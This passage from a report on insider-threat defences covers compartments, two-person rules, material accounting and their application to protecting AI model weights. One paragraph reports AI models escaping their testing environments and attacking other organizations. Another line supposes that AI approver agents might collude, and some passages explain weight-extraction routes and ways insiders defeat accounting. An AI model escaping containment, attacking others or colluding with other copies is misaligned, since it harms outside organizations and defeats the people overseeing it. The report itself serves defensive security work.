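Operators divide areas so that no one person can enter every room that a malicious act would require. If pumps A and B both cool a pool of used fuel, the crew that services A should have no access to B. The IAEA wants operators to set rules for each area on who needs to enter it, and to review them whenever the process or the layout changes.

Dividing duties means, for example, that the worker who weighs uranium powder doesn't also keep the inventory. Someone who did both could take 100 grams and record the batch as 100 grams lighter. In computing, this includes the principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the permissions its user's work requires. An engineer who monitors a process's temperature needs to read the sensor but not change the alarm setting.

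Operators limit when a permission works. A custodian's badge might open the vault only during weekday shifts, and a different access list might apply during a maintenance outage, when many temporary workers are on site. The IAEA also suggests a daily or weekly schedule of approved work, so that people who do a job routinely can't do it whenever they like.

Information can be split in the same way. The driver of a plutonium shipment needs the route, and the custodian who packs it needs the exact quantity and form, but neither needs what the other knows. Under this need-to-know rule, seniority alone doesn't entitle anyone to a document. The IAEA recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of who opened sensitive information and when, and restricting documents about weaknesses in the security system especially tightly.

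At US power plants, the federal regulation 10 CFR 73.56 applies similar limits to rooms. The company must keep a list of the people who have a continuing need to enter each vital area, and a manager who directs their work must reapprove the list at least every 31 days.

A rough calculation shows how much dividing access can reduce the risk of insider theft. In the earlier vetting example, with 1 would-be thief per 1,000 staff, the chance of at least one among 300 people with full access was about 26 percent. If the theft instead requires access to three compartments, each open to a different group of 100 people, the chance that all three groups include a would-be thief is under 0.1 percent, even without vetting. The three would still have to find one another. This calculation assumes that people become would-be thieves independently, but one thief could recruit the others, and a gang could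 coerce unwilling staff by kidnapping their families.

### A mechanic's day

Under these rules, a mechanic who has to replace a bearing in pump A on a Tuesday might arrive at the gate at 6:45 a.m., show a badge and put a hand on a scanner. Guards search the toolbox, and the mechanic leaves their phone in a locker because it has a camera. The badge opens pump A's room from 7:00 because the job is on the week's approved schedule, but it would not have opened the room on Monday.

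A control room operator, not the mechanic, switches the pump off, and so knows that it is out of service and for how long. When the mechanic opens a drawing of the pump to check a measurement, the document system records the time. The analysis of which pumps must fail together to cause a release is on another system, where the mechanic has no account.

At 10:00, a specialist from the pump's manufacturer arrives. Nobody has assessed the specialist's trustworthiness, so the mechanic escorts them and has a list of what they may do. On the way to lunch, the mechanic tries the wrong door. It stays shut, and the system logs the attempt. A single attempt means little, but security should ask the mechanic about five in a week.

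In the afternoon, a fire drill sends everyone outside, and guards check people for nuclear material as they leave. At the end of the shift, the mechanic walks through a radiation detector and then a metal detector, which is there to catch shielding that could hide nuclear material from the first. Another worker tests the pump before it returns to service.

An honest mechanic needs little more than patience on such a day. But the separation can fail over several months. If a short-staffed supervisor sends the same mechanic to service pump B in June, one person will have worked on both pumps, though never in the same week. A badge system that checks only whether someone may enter today won't catch this, so whoever assigns the work has to check the mechanic's earlier jobs.

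### Escorts and departures

An escort needs to know what a normal repair looks like to recognize sabotage, even from two meters away. US rules let one escort take up to five visitors into a vital area, or ten into other protected parts of a plant, as long as the escort can observe and control them all. Five visitors all using tools seem like a lot for one person to watch.

Vendors of computer systems often want to keep remote access after they install the equipment, which would let them work on it without an escort. The IAEA says operators should limit this access according to the risk, and should not allow it for critical systems, such as those relevant to safety.

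The IAEA advises operators to cancel access, change codes and use a nondisclosure agreement when someone leaves the organization or when their position or contract ends. The agreement is only a deterrent, but the other two measures can't protect information the person remembers.

People can do serious damage to an organization after they leave it. Sudhish Ramesh, an engineer at the technology company Cisco, resigned in April 2018. Five months later he got into the company's cloud servers and deleted 456 virtual machines. According to the US Justice Department, this shut down more than 16,000 accounts on a Cisco messaging and video service for up to two weeks and cost the company about $2.4 million, including refunds. Ramesh pleaded guilty.

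Managers can more easily overlook a job change than a departure, because the person still works there. After four transfers, an engineer may have the permissions of five jobs. RAND recommended that nobody at a lab have persistent access to sensitive systems, and that permissions expire unless someone renews them.

### Guards and administrators

A facility needs people to patrol the vault, run the badge system and administer the network, and these people can get around many of the limits on everyone else. A senior Russian nuclear security manager quoted by Bunn and Sagan called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries".

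In the database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Whether guards were more likely to steal than other employees depends on their share of the staff. If guards were 10 percent of the staff, each was about six times as likely to steal as another employee, but if they were 41 percent, as they might be at a warehouse overnight, they were no more likely. A manager can't assume that adding guards makes a site safer, since each guard knows the patrols and may have keys.

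Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. He also changed how he contacted the Russians when he felt close to being caught, and avoided transfers that would have required a polygraph. The FBI could have kept files on suspected insiders where ordinary analysts couldn't search them, and set an alert for employees who looked themselves up.

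AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a court filing in the case of the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with hiding a recording device. The engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool that can search the whole company gets around limits on what each person can see unless it checks each user's permissions.

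Network administrators are hard to restrict because their job includes managing other people's access. Edward Snowden, who leaked classified files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, was a contractor administering computer systems there. That August, the agency's director said it planned to cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent, mostly through automation. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Anne Neuberger, the NSA's chief risk officer after the leaks, described extensive monitoring for unusual behavior. The agency also introduced independent audits and required a second sign-off for high-risk tasks.

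The IAEA tells operators to protect the machines that make badges, their spare parts and the systems that grant permissions. Authorized staff should test security equipment after maintenance, before it returns to service. The IAEA also says to monitor the people who search a transport vehicle before loading, because a searcher could plant something in it.

Dividing duties also helps. One person can print badges while another decides which doors they open, and an administrator can back up an encrypted file without having the key. If a separate team runs the system that stores the logs, the person who changes a permission can't also erase the record of the change. A few people will still know enough to defeat these measures, and Bunn and Sagan want especially strong reviews and monitoring for them.

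### What compartments cost

Work slows down when people have to ask for access, and some never learn things they need to know. In the memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the physicist Richard Feynman gave a wartime example from the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant's smaller quantities were safe. Workers were storing the uranium in solution, and they didn't know that a chain reaction needs far less uranium in water than a bomb does. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and Feynman had to go there and explain the physics, which had been kept secret from the workers.

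Scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had more freedom. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, resisted the army's wish to keep research groups apart, and open discussion probably sped up the work. It also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, give the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Dividing information can also keep a warning from the person who would understand it. Before the Fort Hood shooting, an FBI-led task force had Nidal Hasan's emails and his army colleagues had heard his opinions, but nobody combined the two. According to Bunn and Sagan, a junior Defense Department official on the task force checked only Hasan's formal evaluations, decided the emails were research and didn't tell Hasan's superiors about them. A site that divides information therefore needs someone with access across the divisions, and has to watch that person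 more closely than most.

### Rules that staff ignore

Bunn and Sagan write that employees typically don't follow rules they think are senseless, and can come to see security as someone else's problem. Staff at one Russian nuclear site left a security door propped open on the day US auditors came to photograph it. Bunn and Sagan cite one security expert's guess that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organization are pointless, ineffective or harmful. The number of such rules could grow, because each incident adds a rule and nobody gets promoted for removing one.

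A rule that people work around can be worse than no rule. If a researcher has to wait four days for permission to open a dataset, a colleague may send them a copy that nobody is tracking. Managers can look for such rules by asking staff which ones they work around, as long as nobody gets into trouble for answering honestly. They can also measure how long requests take. Cutting the wait to an hour would probably improve security more than another reminder about the policy.

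### Using a model without holding its weights

Researchers at an AI lab run, alter and inspect models every day, so the lab can't lock its weights away like plutonium in a vault. But people can use a model without having a copy of its weights, as customers already do when they send text to a company's servers and read the reply.

RAND's Level 3 benchmark extends the idea to staff. Even authorized employees could not read the weights from an ordinary work computer, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. They would instead use one of several controlled routes, which the table below matches to common jobs.

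| Job | What the person needs to do | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how a model answers questions | Send text and read replies | Text interface |
| Training a model further | Send examples and corrections | Service that keeps the weights on the server |
| Studying how a model works internally | Run their own code on the weights | Server that limits how much data can leave |
| Examining the weights without restrictions | Use any code and see any output | Isolated room where storage devices can't enter or leave |

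RAND suggests two functions that would let researchers train a model further without seeing its weights. One takes an input and returns the result from the model's final layer. The other takes gradients, numbers that indicate how the result should change, and works backward through the model to the input.

An interface can still leak the weights if its designers are careless. If a function returns the weight at a chosen position, someone who calls it a million times a second could copy a trillion weights in less than 12 days. Even a text interface can reveal information about a model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's public interface for less than $20. A thief can also train a new model to imitate an existing model's answers, which is called distillation.

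These leaks are much smaller or slower than copying a file, so controlled interfaces could greatly reduce the number of people with full access. RAND's Level 3 limits add up to at most 170 people, under 6 percent of a lab with 3,000 staff. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs wouldn't require reading the weights of the full frontier model. That is more plausible for product teams than for people who invent training methods, who may not know in advance what they will need to inspect.

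### What the labs have restricted

Much of what the public knows about restrictions at AI labs concerns buildings and projects. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to a Financial Times report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, a description too general to show how many people can reach its weights.

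OpenAI has also used "tents" to limit who can discuss a project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that staff working on the model later released as o1 had to check that colleagues were part of the project before talking about it in shared offices.

OpenAI's code seems to have been less divided than its offices. Five people familiar with the company, cited by AsiaOne, said that anyone with access to its code could see details of many unrelated projects, some of them sensitive. The company stored most of its code in one shared repository (a monorepo). OpenAI says that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo doesn't contain model weights.

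Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that a monorepo makes it easier to work across projects but doesn't isolate them. In less than 72 hours, researchers at the security startup Hacktron got from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to an employee's account, and from there to the company's monorepo. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code. Hackers who take over an employee's account can reach whatever the employee can, so limiting employees' access also protects against outsiders.

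In August 2026, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April, wrote that AI leaders facing competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Moving that many engineers suggests that OpenAI is now willing to give up some speed, or that it had a lot of catching up to do on security.

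OpenAI said in June 2024 that it kept its model weights in storage with limited exposure to the internet and required several people to approve access. Hardware could provide stronger protection through confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code the lab has approved in advance, so even the server's administrator can't read them. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing in 2024, although the versions then available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks. In 2026, the experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities, and ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. These rankings suggest that much of the hardware protection still has to be built or put into use.

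### Safety research and oversight of leaders

Heavy restriction could slow safety research. RAND acknowledges that popular interpretability software fails its Level 3 test because the software gives users full access to the weights. Limits on outgoing data would also be a problem. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, saving one set of internal values per layer takes about 4 megabytes for each token of text. RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte a month would cover about 240 tokens, less than a page.

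Researchers can avoid most of this problem by running the analysis on the protected server and taking away only the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, already lets researchers study the internals of large open models remotely. The main burden is therefore building good tools and learning to use them. A lab in a hurry might build tools for its product teams first and restrict safety researchers' access before theirs are ready. It could prevent this by restricting each team's access only once that team's tools work.

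Some researchers might leave anyway. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. Asking 50 people to work in an isolated room is a much smaller imposition.

The harder problem is that limiting access may leave fewer people able to notice misconduct by a lab's leaders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives about poor security around the company's models. The executives said the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organizations. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. If each employee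 could see only a small part of the work, fewer of them could raise such concerns.

Employees don't need a copy of the weights to see that a test is unsafe, so a lab can restrict its weights very tightly and still let many people read safety test results, incident reports and release plans. Secret projects threaten oversight more than restrictions on weights do, because they limit what people know, and the leaders whose conduct may be in question can decide who joins them. Before restricting a document, a lab should ask whether a thief could use it. A report that a model deceived its testers would usually be of little use to a thief, but a test result that explains how to make a pathogen would need strict protection.

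The same limits should apply to executives, whom the IAEA also counts as insiders. A chief executive rarely needs direct access to the weights, and should not be able to use an unreleased model without leaving a record. A lab could also let a few safety staff see the documents and test results of every restricted project. These staff would report directly to the board, and removing them would require the board's approval. They should not also have access to the weights, because spies would have good reason to target them.

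## Requiring two people for critical actions

Some jobs are hard to divide between people. For example, whoever opens the vault can reach the plutonium. For these jobs, nuclear sites use the two-person rule, which requires two authorized and knowledgeable people to be present and able to observe each other.

The IAEA attaches several conditions to the rule:

- Both people have the training to recognize an unauthorized act or an incorrect procedure.
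- Each has an unobstructed view of the other and of the nuclear material.
- Either can report a problem in time for guards to prevent a theft.
- Managers rotate the pairs whenever possible, because long friendship or association makes people complacent.

A second person in the room can catch a wrong action only if they can see the work and understand it. A guard who accompanies a chemist may see everything clearly but not know whether the beaker should hold 40 grams or 400. Another chemist would know the right amount but couldn't check it if a cabinet blocked their view.

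The IAEA recommends constant surveillance whenever anyone is in an "inner area", the zone that holds Category I material, and gives the two-person rule as one way to provide it. It also suggests the rule for preparing shipments, when an insider could secretly add extra material to an authorized load. Surveillance by coworkers, managers, automated systems or a combination of these can replace the rule. Cameras avoid the risk that coworkers become friends and watch each other less closely, but a recording that someone reviews the next morning is more useful for investigating a theft than for stopping it.

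Under US rules for power reactors that receive fresh fuel containing plutonium, the security supervisor and the operations manager on shift must both agree before anyone unlocks the equipment that moves the fuel, and an armed officer must watch the move. The two approvers come from different departments, so they are less likely to share a boss who wants the job finished.

### The arithmetic of pairs

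Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 would take part in a theft. If a plant picks two people at random for each job, both will be would-be thieves about once in a million pairings. With 10 pairs a day, 250 days a year, the plant would expect one such pair every 400 years. If people did those jobs alone, would-be thieves would do two or three of them every year.

But insiders can look for accomplices. If each colleague has a 0.1 percent chance of being willing, an insider who can approach 50 of them has about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one accomplice (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 50). If one in five honest colleagues would report the approach, the chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports it falls to about 0.5 percent. A careful insider would approach only people with debts or a grudge. If that raised each person's chance of agreeing to 1 percent, and nobody reported anything,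 the insider would find an accomplice among 50 such people about 40 percent of the time.

This is why it matters who chooses the pairs. If the insider can pick a partner, one willing colleague in the whole department is enough. If managers draw the partner at random each day from 50 colleagues, the insider and the accomplice will work together about 5 days a year. The thief in the earlier example, who took 14 grams of plutonium a day, needed 143 days to pass the Category I threshold, which would take almost 29 years at 5 days a year.

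Rotation protects less against an abrupt theft, because two accomplices need only one shift together, and random daily pairing would almost certainly give them one within a year. Managers can make that shift harder to exploit by announcing the pairs only when work starts, which leaves the accomplices little time to arrange tools or a driver. Rotation also introduces an insider to more possible accomplices than a permanent pairing would, but this seems acceptable because a permanent partner who gives in once is available every day afterwards.

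### Shared motives and wandering attention

The one-in-a-million figure assumes that each person's willingness is independent of the other's. People who work together may have the same bad manager, support the same cause or be approached by the same recruiter. If a corrupt employee's partner had a 5 percent chance of being willing, 1 pair in 20,000 would be corrupt, 50 times the original estimate.

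The two bodyguards who killed Indira Gandhi seem to have shared a motive. Both were Sikhs, and the army had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple a few months earlier. One was a long-serving favorite of the prime minister and the other was new to the team, so mixing experienced and new staff did not protect her.

Conspiracies made up 10 percent of the crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite. That is far more than random pairing would produce, but it doesn't measure how likely a colleague is to agree to join a crime. The database counts crimes that happened, many of which one person could have committed alone. A site that requires two people would presumably deter some lone thieves and push others to recruit. Insiders have conspired at nuclear sites too. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium,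 potentially enough for a bomb.

Inattention is probably a bigger weakness than collusion. The table shows how often a corrupt insider would get past a partner under different assumptions.

| Partner | Chance of getting past |
|---|---|
| Random, and always notices a wrong act | 0.1% |
| Chosen by the insider from 50 colleagues | 5% |
| Random, but 5% likely to share the insider's motive | 5% |
| Random, and notices 90% of wrong acts | 10% |
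| Random, and notices half of wrong acts | 50% |

An honest partner would have to notice 99.9 percent of wrong acts for inattention to be as rare as corruption. Someone who steals repeatedly is easier to catch. A partner who notices only 30 percent of thefts has about a 97 percent chance of catching someone who steals ten times, unless the thief has found a blind spot that is there every time.

Research in hospitals gives some evidence of how well people check each other. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give medicines that required a second nurse's check. Only about 1 percent of the checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could have influenced the second. These nurses were trying to catch honest mistakes, and someone hiding a theft would choose their words more carefully to mislead the second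 person.

### The Northern Bank robbery

In December 2004, thieves took about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves arrived at the managers' homes dressed as police officers, kidnapped their families and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly and faking the kidnapping. The manager denied it and was acquitted.

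Multiplying the chances that each person is corrupt understates the risk from coercion, because the thieves choose both people. To coerce a second keyholder, a gang might kidnap a second family, which roughly doubles its work but doesn't make success far less likely. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of major crimes that concluded such tactics often succeed.

The gang has to know whose families to take. If the bank had chosen the two keyholders at random that morning, the thieves would have needed to take many more families hostage or have a source inside. Another common defense is a duress code, which seems to work normally but silently alerts security, but a parent whose children are hostages may not dare to use it. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the victims' courage would be better, such as keeping the vault shut until someone in another building, whose identity the gang doesn't know, has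 spoken to both managers and released a time lock.

### Doel 4

In August 2014, someone opened a valve at the Belgian reactor Doel 4 and drained the oil that lubricated its steam turbine. The loss of oil wrecked the turbine, and the reactor stayed shut down until December. NTI puts the damage at roughly €30 million. The inquiry ended without charges.

The operator, Electrabel, reportedly responded by adding cameras, tightening access controls and requiring staff to enter some areas in pairs. The plant had detected the damage almost immediately, but investigators could not identify who caused it. Requiring pairs would help with this because a saboteur's partner would be a witness. It could also deter non-violent insiders, whom the IAEA expects to stop if they are likely to be identified.

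Doel also shows that it is hard to decide where to require two people. The turbine is outside the nuclear part of the plant, so a site that used pairs only in its most dangerous areas might not have required them there. Staffing one extra post around the clock takes about five people. If each costs €100,000 a year, the damage cost as much as staffing that post for 60 years, but nobody knew in advance which valve to watch. Cameras and locked valves are a cheaper way to cover a large turbine hall, and pairs make more sense in the few places where one act could do enormous harm.

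### Can extra people make a site less secure?

Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that adding guards can reduce security. Each new guard might be an insider. People also take less care when they believe a colleague will catch what they miss. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, cancelling the benefit of the extra protection.

Whether adding a person raises or lowers the risk depends on what that person can do alone. If 20 guards can each open a vault, and 1 guard in 1,000 is corrupt, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one of them would rob it. With 40 guards, the chance is almost 4 percent. Under a two-person rule, a thief needs the second person's cooperation, so adding that person lowers the risk.

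Sagan's other two points apply to pairs as much as to guards. Each partner can assume that the other is watching, and a lab that introduces two-party authorization, the computing counterpart of the two-person rule, might feel safe enough to give more people access. Suppose 50 people can each copy the model weights alone, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being someone who would steal them. The chance that the group includes at least one such person is about 4.9 percent. If the lab starts requiring two people but lets the group grow to 300, the chance that it includes at least two would-be thieves is still about 3.7 percent. With the new rule and only 50 people, that chance would be about 0.1 percent. A lab should therefore introduce the rule without treating it as a reason to widen access.

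### The NSA after Snowden

After Snowden's leaks, the NSA tried the rule on computer administrators. Its director, Keith Alexander, promised a "two-man rule" for about 1,000 of them. A press report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) described it as a second check on each attempt to access sensitive information. According to an account carried by LinuxSecurity, an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present, and the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix.

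Having a second person in the room takes far more staff time than having one approve each action. Suppose each of the 1,000 administrators does 20 sensitive things a day. If an approval takes one minute, the agency needs about 42 full-time approvers. If a colleague has to watch each task for 15 minutes, it needs 625. Any large organization that tries to use the rule for everyday computer work will feel pressure to replace watching with quick approvals.

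The NSA was slow to apply the two-person rule even to physical access. In 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of the agency's 40 post-Snowden security measures and found two-person access to data centers and machine rooms only partly in place. Auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also reported some partly finished measures as complete, and it had not reduced the number of people with privileged access, despite its earlier plan to cut administrators. NSA officials replied that they had moved quickly because the risk was urgent.

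The NSA (2018) said its management agreed with all the recommendations in its inspector general's latest report. A year later, Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was still citing data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, even though the NSA had money, legal authority and a humiliating breach to motivate it. An AI lab that announces a two-person rule should expect implementation to take years and should have someone independent check that the controls are in place.

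Requiring two logins also doesn't guarantee that two people are involved, because an insider with a colleague's login could approve their own requests. In February 2014, the NSA told Congress that one of Snowden's colleagues had typed a password at Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it. Snowden had said the month before that he never stole any passwords.

### Code review

AI labs already have a version of the two-person rule in code review, where a second engineer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the company's software. The reviewer sees the exact change and can take as long as necessary. In that respect, review is better than watching someone type, since an observer can't tell what a 500-line script will do as it scrolls past. Code review would also have been the next obstacle for the outside researchers who reached OpenAI's code through an employee's account.

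However, reviewers miss many security flaws. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known flaws. No one found them all, and about one in five found none. Those flaws were ordinary mistakes, whereas a saboteur would try to make a flaw look innocent and could spread it over several changes that go to different reviewers.

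Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Tan first contributed useful code for about two years, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. After gaining shared control of the project, Tan hid the backdoor in what looked like test files. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. Unlike this volunteer project, a lab knows who its employees are, but its software depends on many such projects, and its own reviewers can be just as busy as the XZ Utils maintainer.

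Review works best if computers enforce it. A lab can set its servers to refuse any program without a record of approval, so that an engineer can't test one version with a colleague and then run a different one alone.

### Approving a request or watching the work

In two-party authorization for model weights, an engineer usually requests access and gives a reason, and a colleague clicks a button to approve. The colleague may be fully authorized to approve, but a quick click does not meet most of the conditions that nuclear facilities set for a two-person rule.

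| Nuclear condition | What a quick approval lacks | How a lab could restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Both can recognize a wrong act | The approver may not know the system | Accept approvals only from people trained on it |
| Each can see the other and the material | The approver sees a stated reason, not the act | Show the exact command, files and destination, and run only that |
| Either can report in time | The approver has moved on before the copying starts | Delay large transfers and give the approver a way to stop them |
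| Managers rotate the pairs | The engineer asks a friend | Draw approvers at random from outside the team |

The missing view is the most serious of these gaps. An engineer who is given eight hours of access to "debug an evaluation" can do anything that access allows. Approving one specific action is much safer, but it suits routine transfers better than research, where people choose what to run next based on the last result. For open-ended work, the lab could record the session and have a qualified colleague follow it live or review it the same day, though same-day review is acceptable only if the weights can't leave in the meantime.

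An approver has less time to stop the copying of a model than the removal of material from a vault. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy. If the lab limits outgoing data to 1 gigabyte an hour, the same copy takes almost six weeks, so an approver who has second thoughts can still stop it.

Random selection also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose 10 percent of approvers would approve a bad request. An insider who can resubmit it to a new approver each time has about a 65 percent chance of getting it approved within ten attempts. The system should send a repeated request back to the person who refused it and report the refusal to security. The IAEA likewise wants sites to investigate attempts to defeat the two-person rule.

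An approver can help a thief without being corrupt. The colleague who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google may have thought of it as a small favor. Far more than 1 employee in 1,000 would do a favor for a friend, and even more would hesitate to refuse a vice president. Drawing approvers from another team makes it less likely that they are friends with the person asking. The lab also needs to make clear that refusing a senior person can't count against the approver, and the chief executive's requests should go through the same system.

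Even a diligent approver will lose concentration after a thousand legitimate requests in a row. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage screeners' X-ray images. A lab could insert fake requests, such as a transfer to an unfamiliar server with a plausible excuse. If approvers accept 8 out of 20, the second person's check fails about 40 percent of the time. The lab could then reduce the number of requests or train the approvers, which would be more useful than adding a third signature.

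For a few actions, a lab should require both people to be physically present. The clearest cases are moving a full copy of the weights out of the protected system and changing the list of people who can approve actions. These should be rare enough that taking an hour of two engineers' time matters little. Meeting in person makes it harder to use a stolen login, and harder to coerce someone at home, where an armed attacker could sit out of view of the camera. AI agents that act as approvers would need separate safeguards, since copies of one model might collude or share the same blind spot.

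Techdirt objected that the NSA's rule would mainly make it harder to expose wrongdoing. If a lab extended the rule to safety test results, an employee worried about a test would have to tell a colleague and leave a record just to see the results.

### What labs disclose

In July 2023, Anthropic recommended that labs use two-party control for every system involved in developing, hosting and deploying frontier models. In May 2025, it said its new protections included two-party authorization for access to model weights, although the accompanying security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. OpenAI, as noted earlier, has also said that it requires several approvals. Google has described an internal system that checks whether production software has been reviewed before it runs, but the description is about Google's services in general and doesn't cover who can copy a model.

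These statements show that the companies accept the principle, but they omit details an outsider would need to judge how it is applied, including who picks the approver, what the approver sees and how often approvers refuse requests. A lab could publish its refusal rate and median approval time without giving much help to a thief. A median of ten seconds, for example, would suggest that approvers were not reviewing requests carefully.

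## Detecting theft and sabotage, and responding

A site can require two people for only a few jobs, and much of the other work happens with nobody watching. The IAEA therefore recommends several more ways to detect a malicious act:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How an insider might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access records | An unscheduled visit to the vault, or repeated wrong PINs | Act during a scheduled visit |
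| Personnel tracking | Several people leaving on one badge | Stay within the usual rooms and hours |
| Searches | A camera, a weapon, or shielding that could hide uranium | Leave during an evacuation, if guards skip the search |
| Surveillance | Someone opening a container that has nothing to do with the job | Work in a blind spot |
| Material accounting | Less uranium than the books show | Take less than the measurements can detect |
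| Computer monitoring | An account reading far more files than usual | Copy slowly |

Insiders may test these measures before attempting theft or sabotage. The IAEA's examples include setting off an alarm to see how guards respond, and carrying a prohibited item through a search to learn how sensitive the detector is. If staff just reset the alarm or confiscate the item without investigating, the insider can use what they learned in a real attempt.

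Signals that mean little separately can be significant together. A technician who opens the vault outside the schedule may have left a tool there, and a container that weighs 60 grams less than last month may point to a badly calibrated scale. If the container was in that vault, the site should look into it. The IAEA wants operators to examine such signals together, but its 2015 guide to nuclear material accounting also recommends that accounting staff and security staff not access each other's systems without permission, partly because either group could include an insider adversary. A site can do both by giving a small team temporary access to both sets of records when something looks wrong.

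### Why delay does less against insiders

Delay gives guards time to arrive, so it helps only after somebody has noticed the theft or sabotage. A safe that takes 20 minutes to drill is good protection against a burglar who has already set off an alarm. It offers much less protection against an employee who is alone with it for an eight-hour night shift, because the employee has time to drill it and may know the combination.

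The IAEA says that locks and restraints close to the material can still work if the area is under continuous surveillance. They may also force an insider to bring in unusual tools, which a search could find. Operators can leave less material within reach by taking only what they need out of locked storage. A saboteur could use strong barriers to keep the guards out, so the IAEA tells designers to make this difficult.

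Delay is even weaker on computer systems, where a valid password works immediately. Over a fast connection, a thief could copy a large model's weights in under half an hour, and an alert on a Sunday night could easily go unread for longer.

### How material accounting works

Uranium powder can't be counted item by item, so a plant that processes it divides the site into areas, measures everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically measures what is inside. The IAEA recommends keeping these areas small, so that a loss can be traced to a few rooms, and preferably making one person responsible for the material in each.

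At the end of each period, the accounting staff calculate:

**Inventory difference = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory**

Suppose an area starts the month with 100 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 40 kg and sends out 38 kg, including measured waste. According to the records, it should hold 102 kg. Staff measure 101.9 kg, so the inventory difference is 100 grams.

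In a store of sealed, numbered items, the difference should be zero, and anything else means an item is missing or the records are wrong. In a processing plant, some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise and powder collects inside pipes and equipment. The question is whether 100 grams is more than these causes would explain.

If the opening and closing measurements each have a standard error of 70 grams, and the totals for receipts and removals 10 grams each, independent errors combine like this:

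√(70² + 10² + 10² + 70²) = 100 grams

A difference of 100 grams is therefore unremarkable. The IAEA lets the national authority set the limits. US rules for plants that process the most dangerous material require an investigation if the difference exceeds both three standard errors and, for highly enriched uranium, 300 grams of uranium-235. In this example both limits are 300 grams, and measurement error alone would cause a false alarm about once every 740 months.

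### Small thefts that add up

An insider who steals 120 grams a month from this area has only about a 4 percent chance of triggering the alarm in any one month. More likely than not, the insider can steal for a whole year without triggering it, taking 1.44 kg in total. The bookkeeping makes the theft harder to detect, because after each inventory the staff adjust the books to match what they measured, which removes last month's loss from this month's calculation.

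The remedy, which the IAEA also recommends, is to add up the differences over several periods. Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so an error in measuring it raises one difference and lowers the next by the same amount. Most of these errors therefore cancel out in the total, while the stolen grams accumulate.

| Month | Stolen so far | Alarm threshold for the running total | Chance that the running total is above it |
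|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 g | 300 g | 4% |
| 2 | 240 g | 303 g | 27% |
| 3 | 360 g | 306 g | 70% |
| 4 | 480 g | 309 g | 95% |
| 12 | 1,440 g | 331 g | Nearly 100% |

The table assumes that the errors are random. If the scale for incoming material always read 0.3 percent low, the books would be short by 120 grams a month, which would hide the theft completely. An insider could cause this by swapping the reference weights that staff use to calibrate the scale, and the IAEA warns operators to keep control of those weights. An insider could also raise the threshold by increasing the standard error, for example by leaving a lot of material in forms that are hard to measure.

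Accounting is also slow. Even in this favorable example, the thief would probably have three or four months' worth of stolen material at home before anybody investigated. If an alarm or a credible tip suggests a theft, the operator can order an emergency inventory of the affected rooms, starting with the most attractive material.

### Leonid Smirnov's theft at Luch

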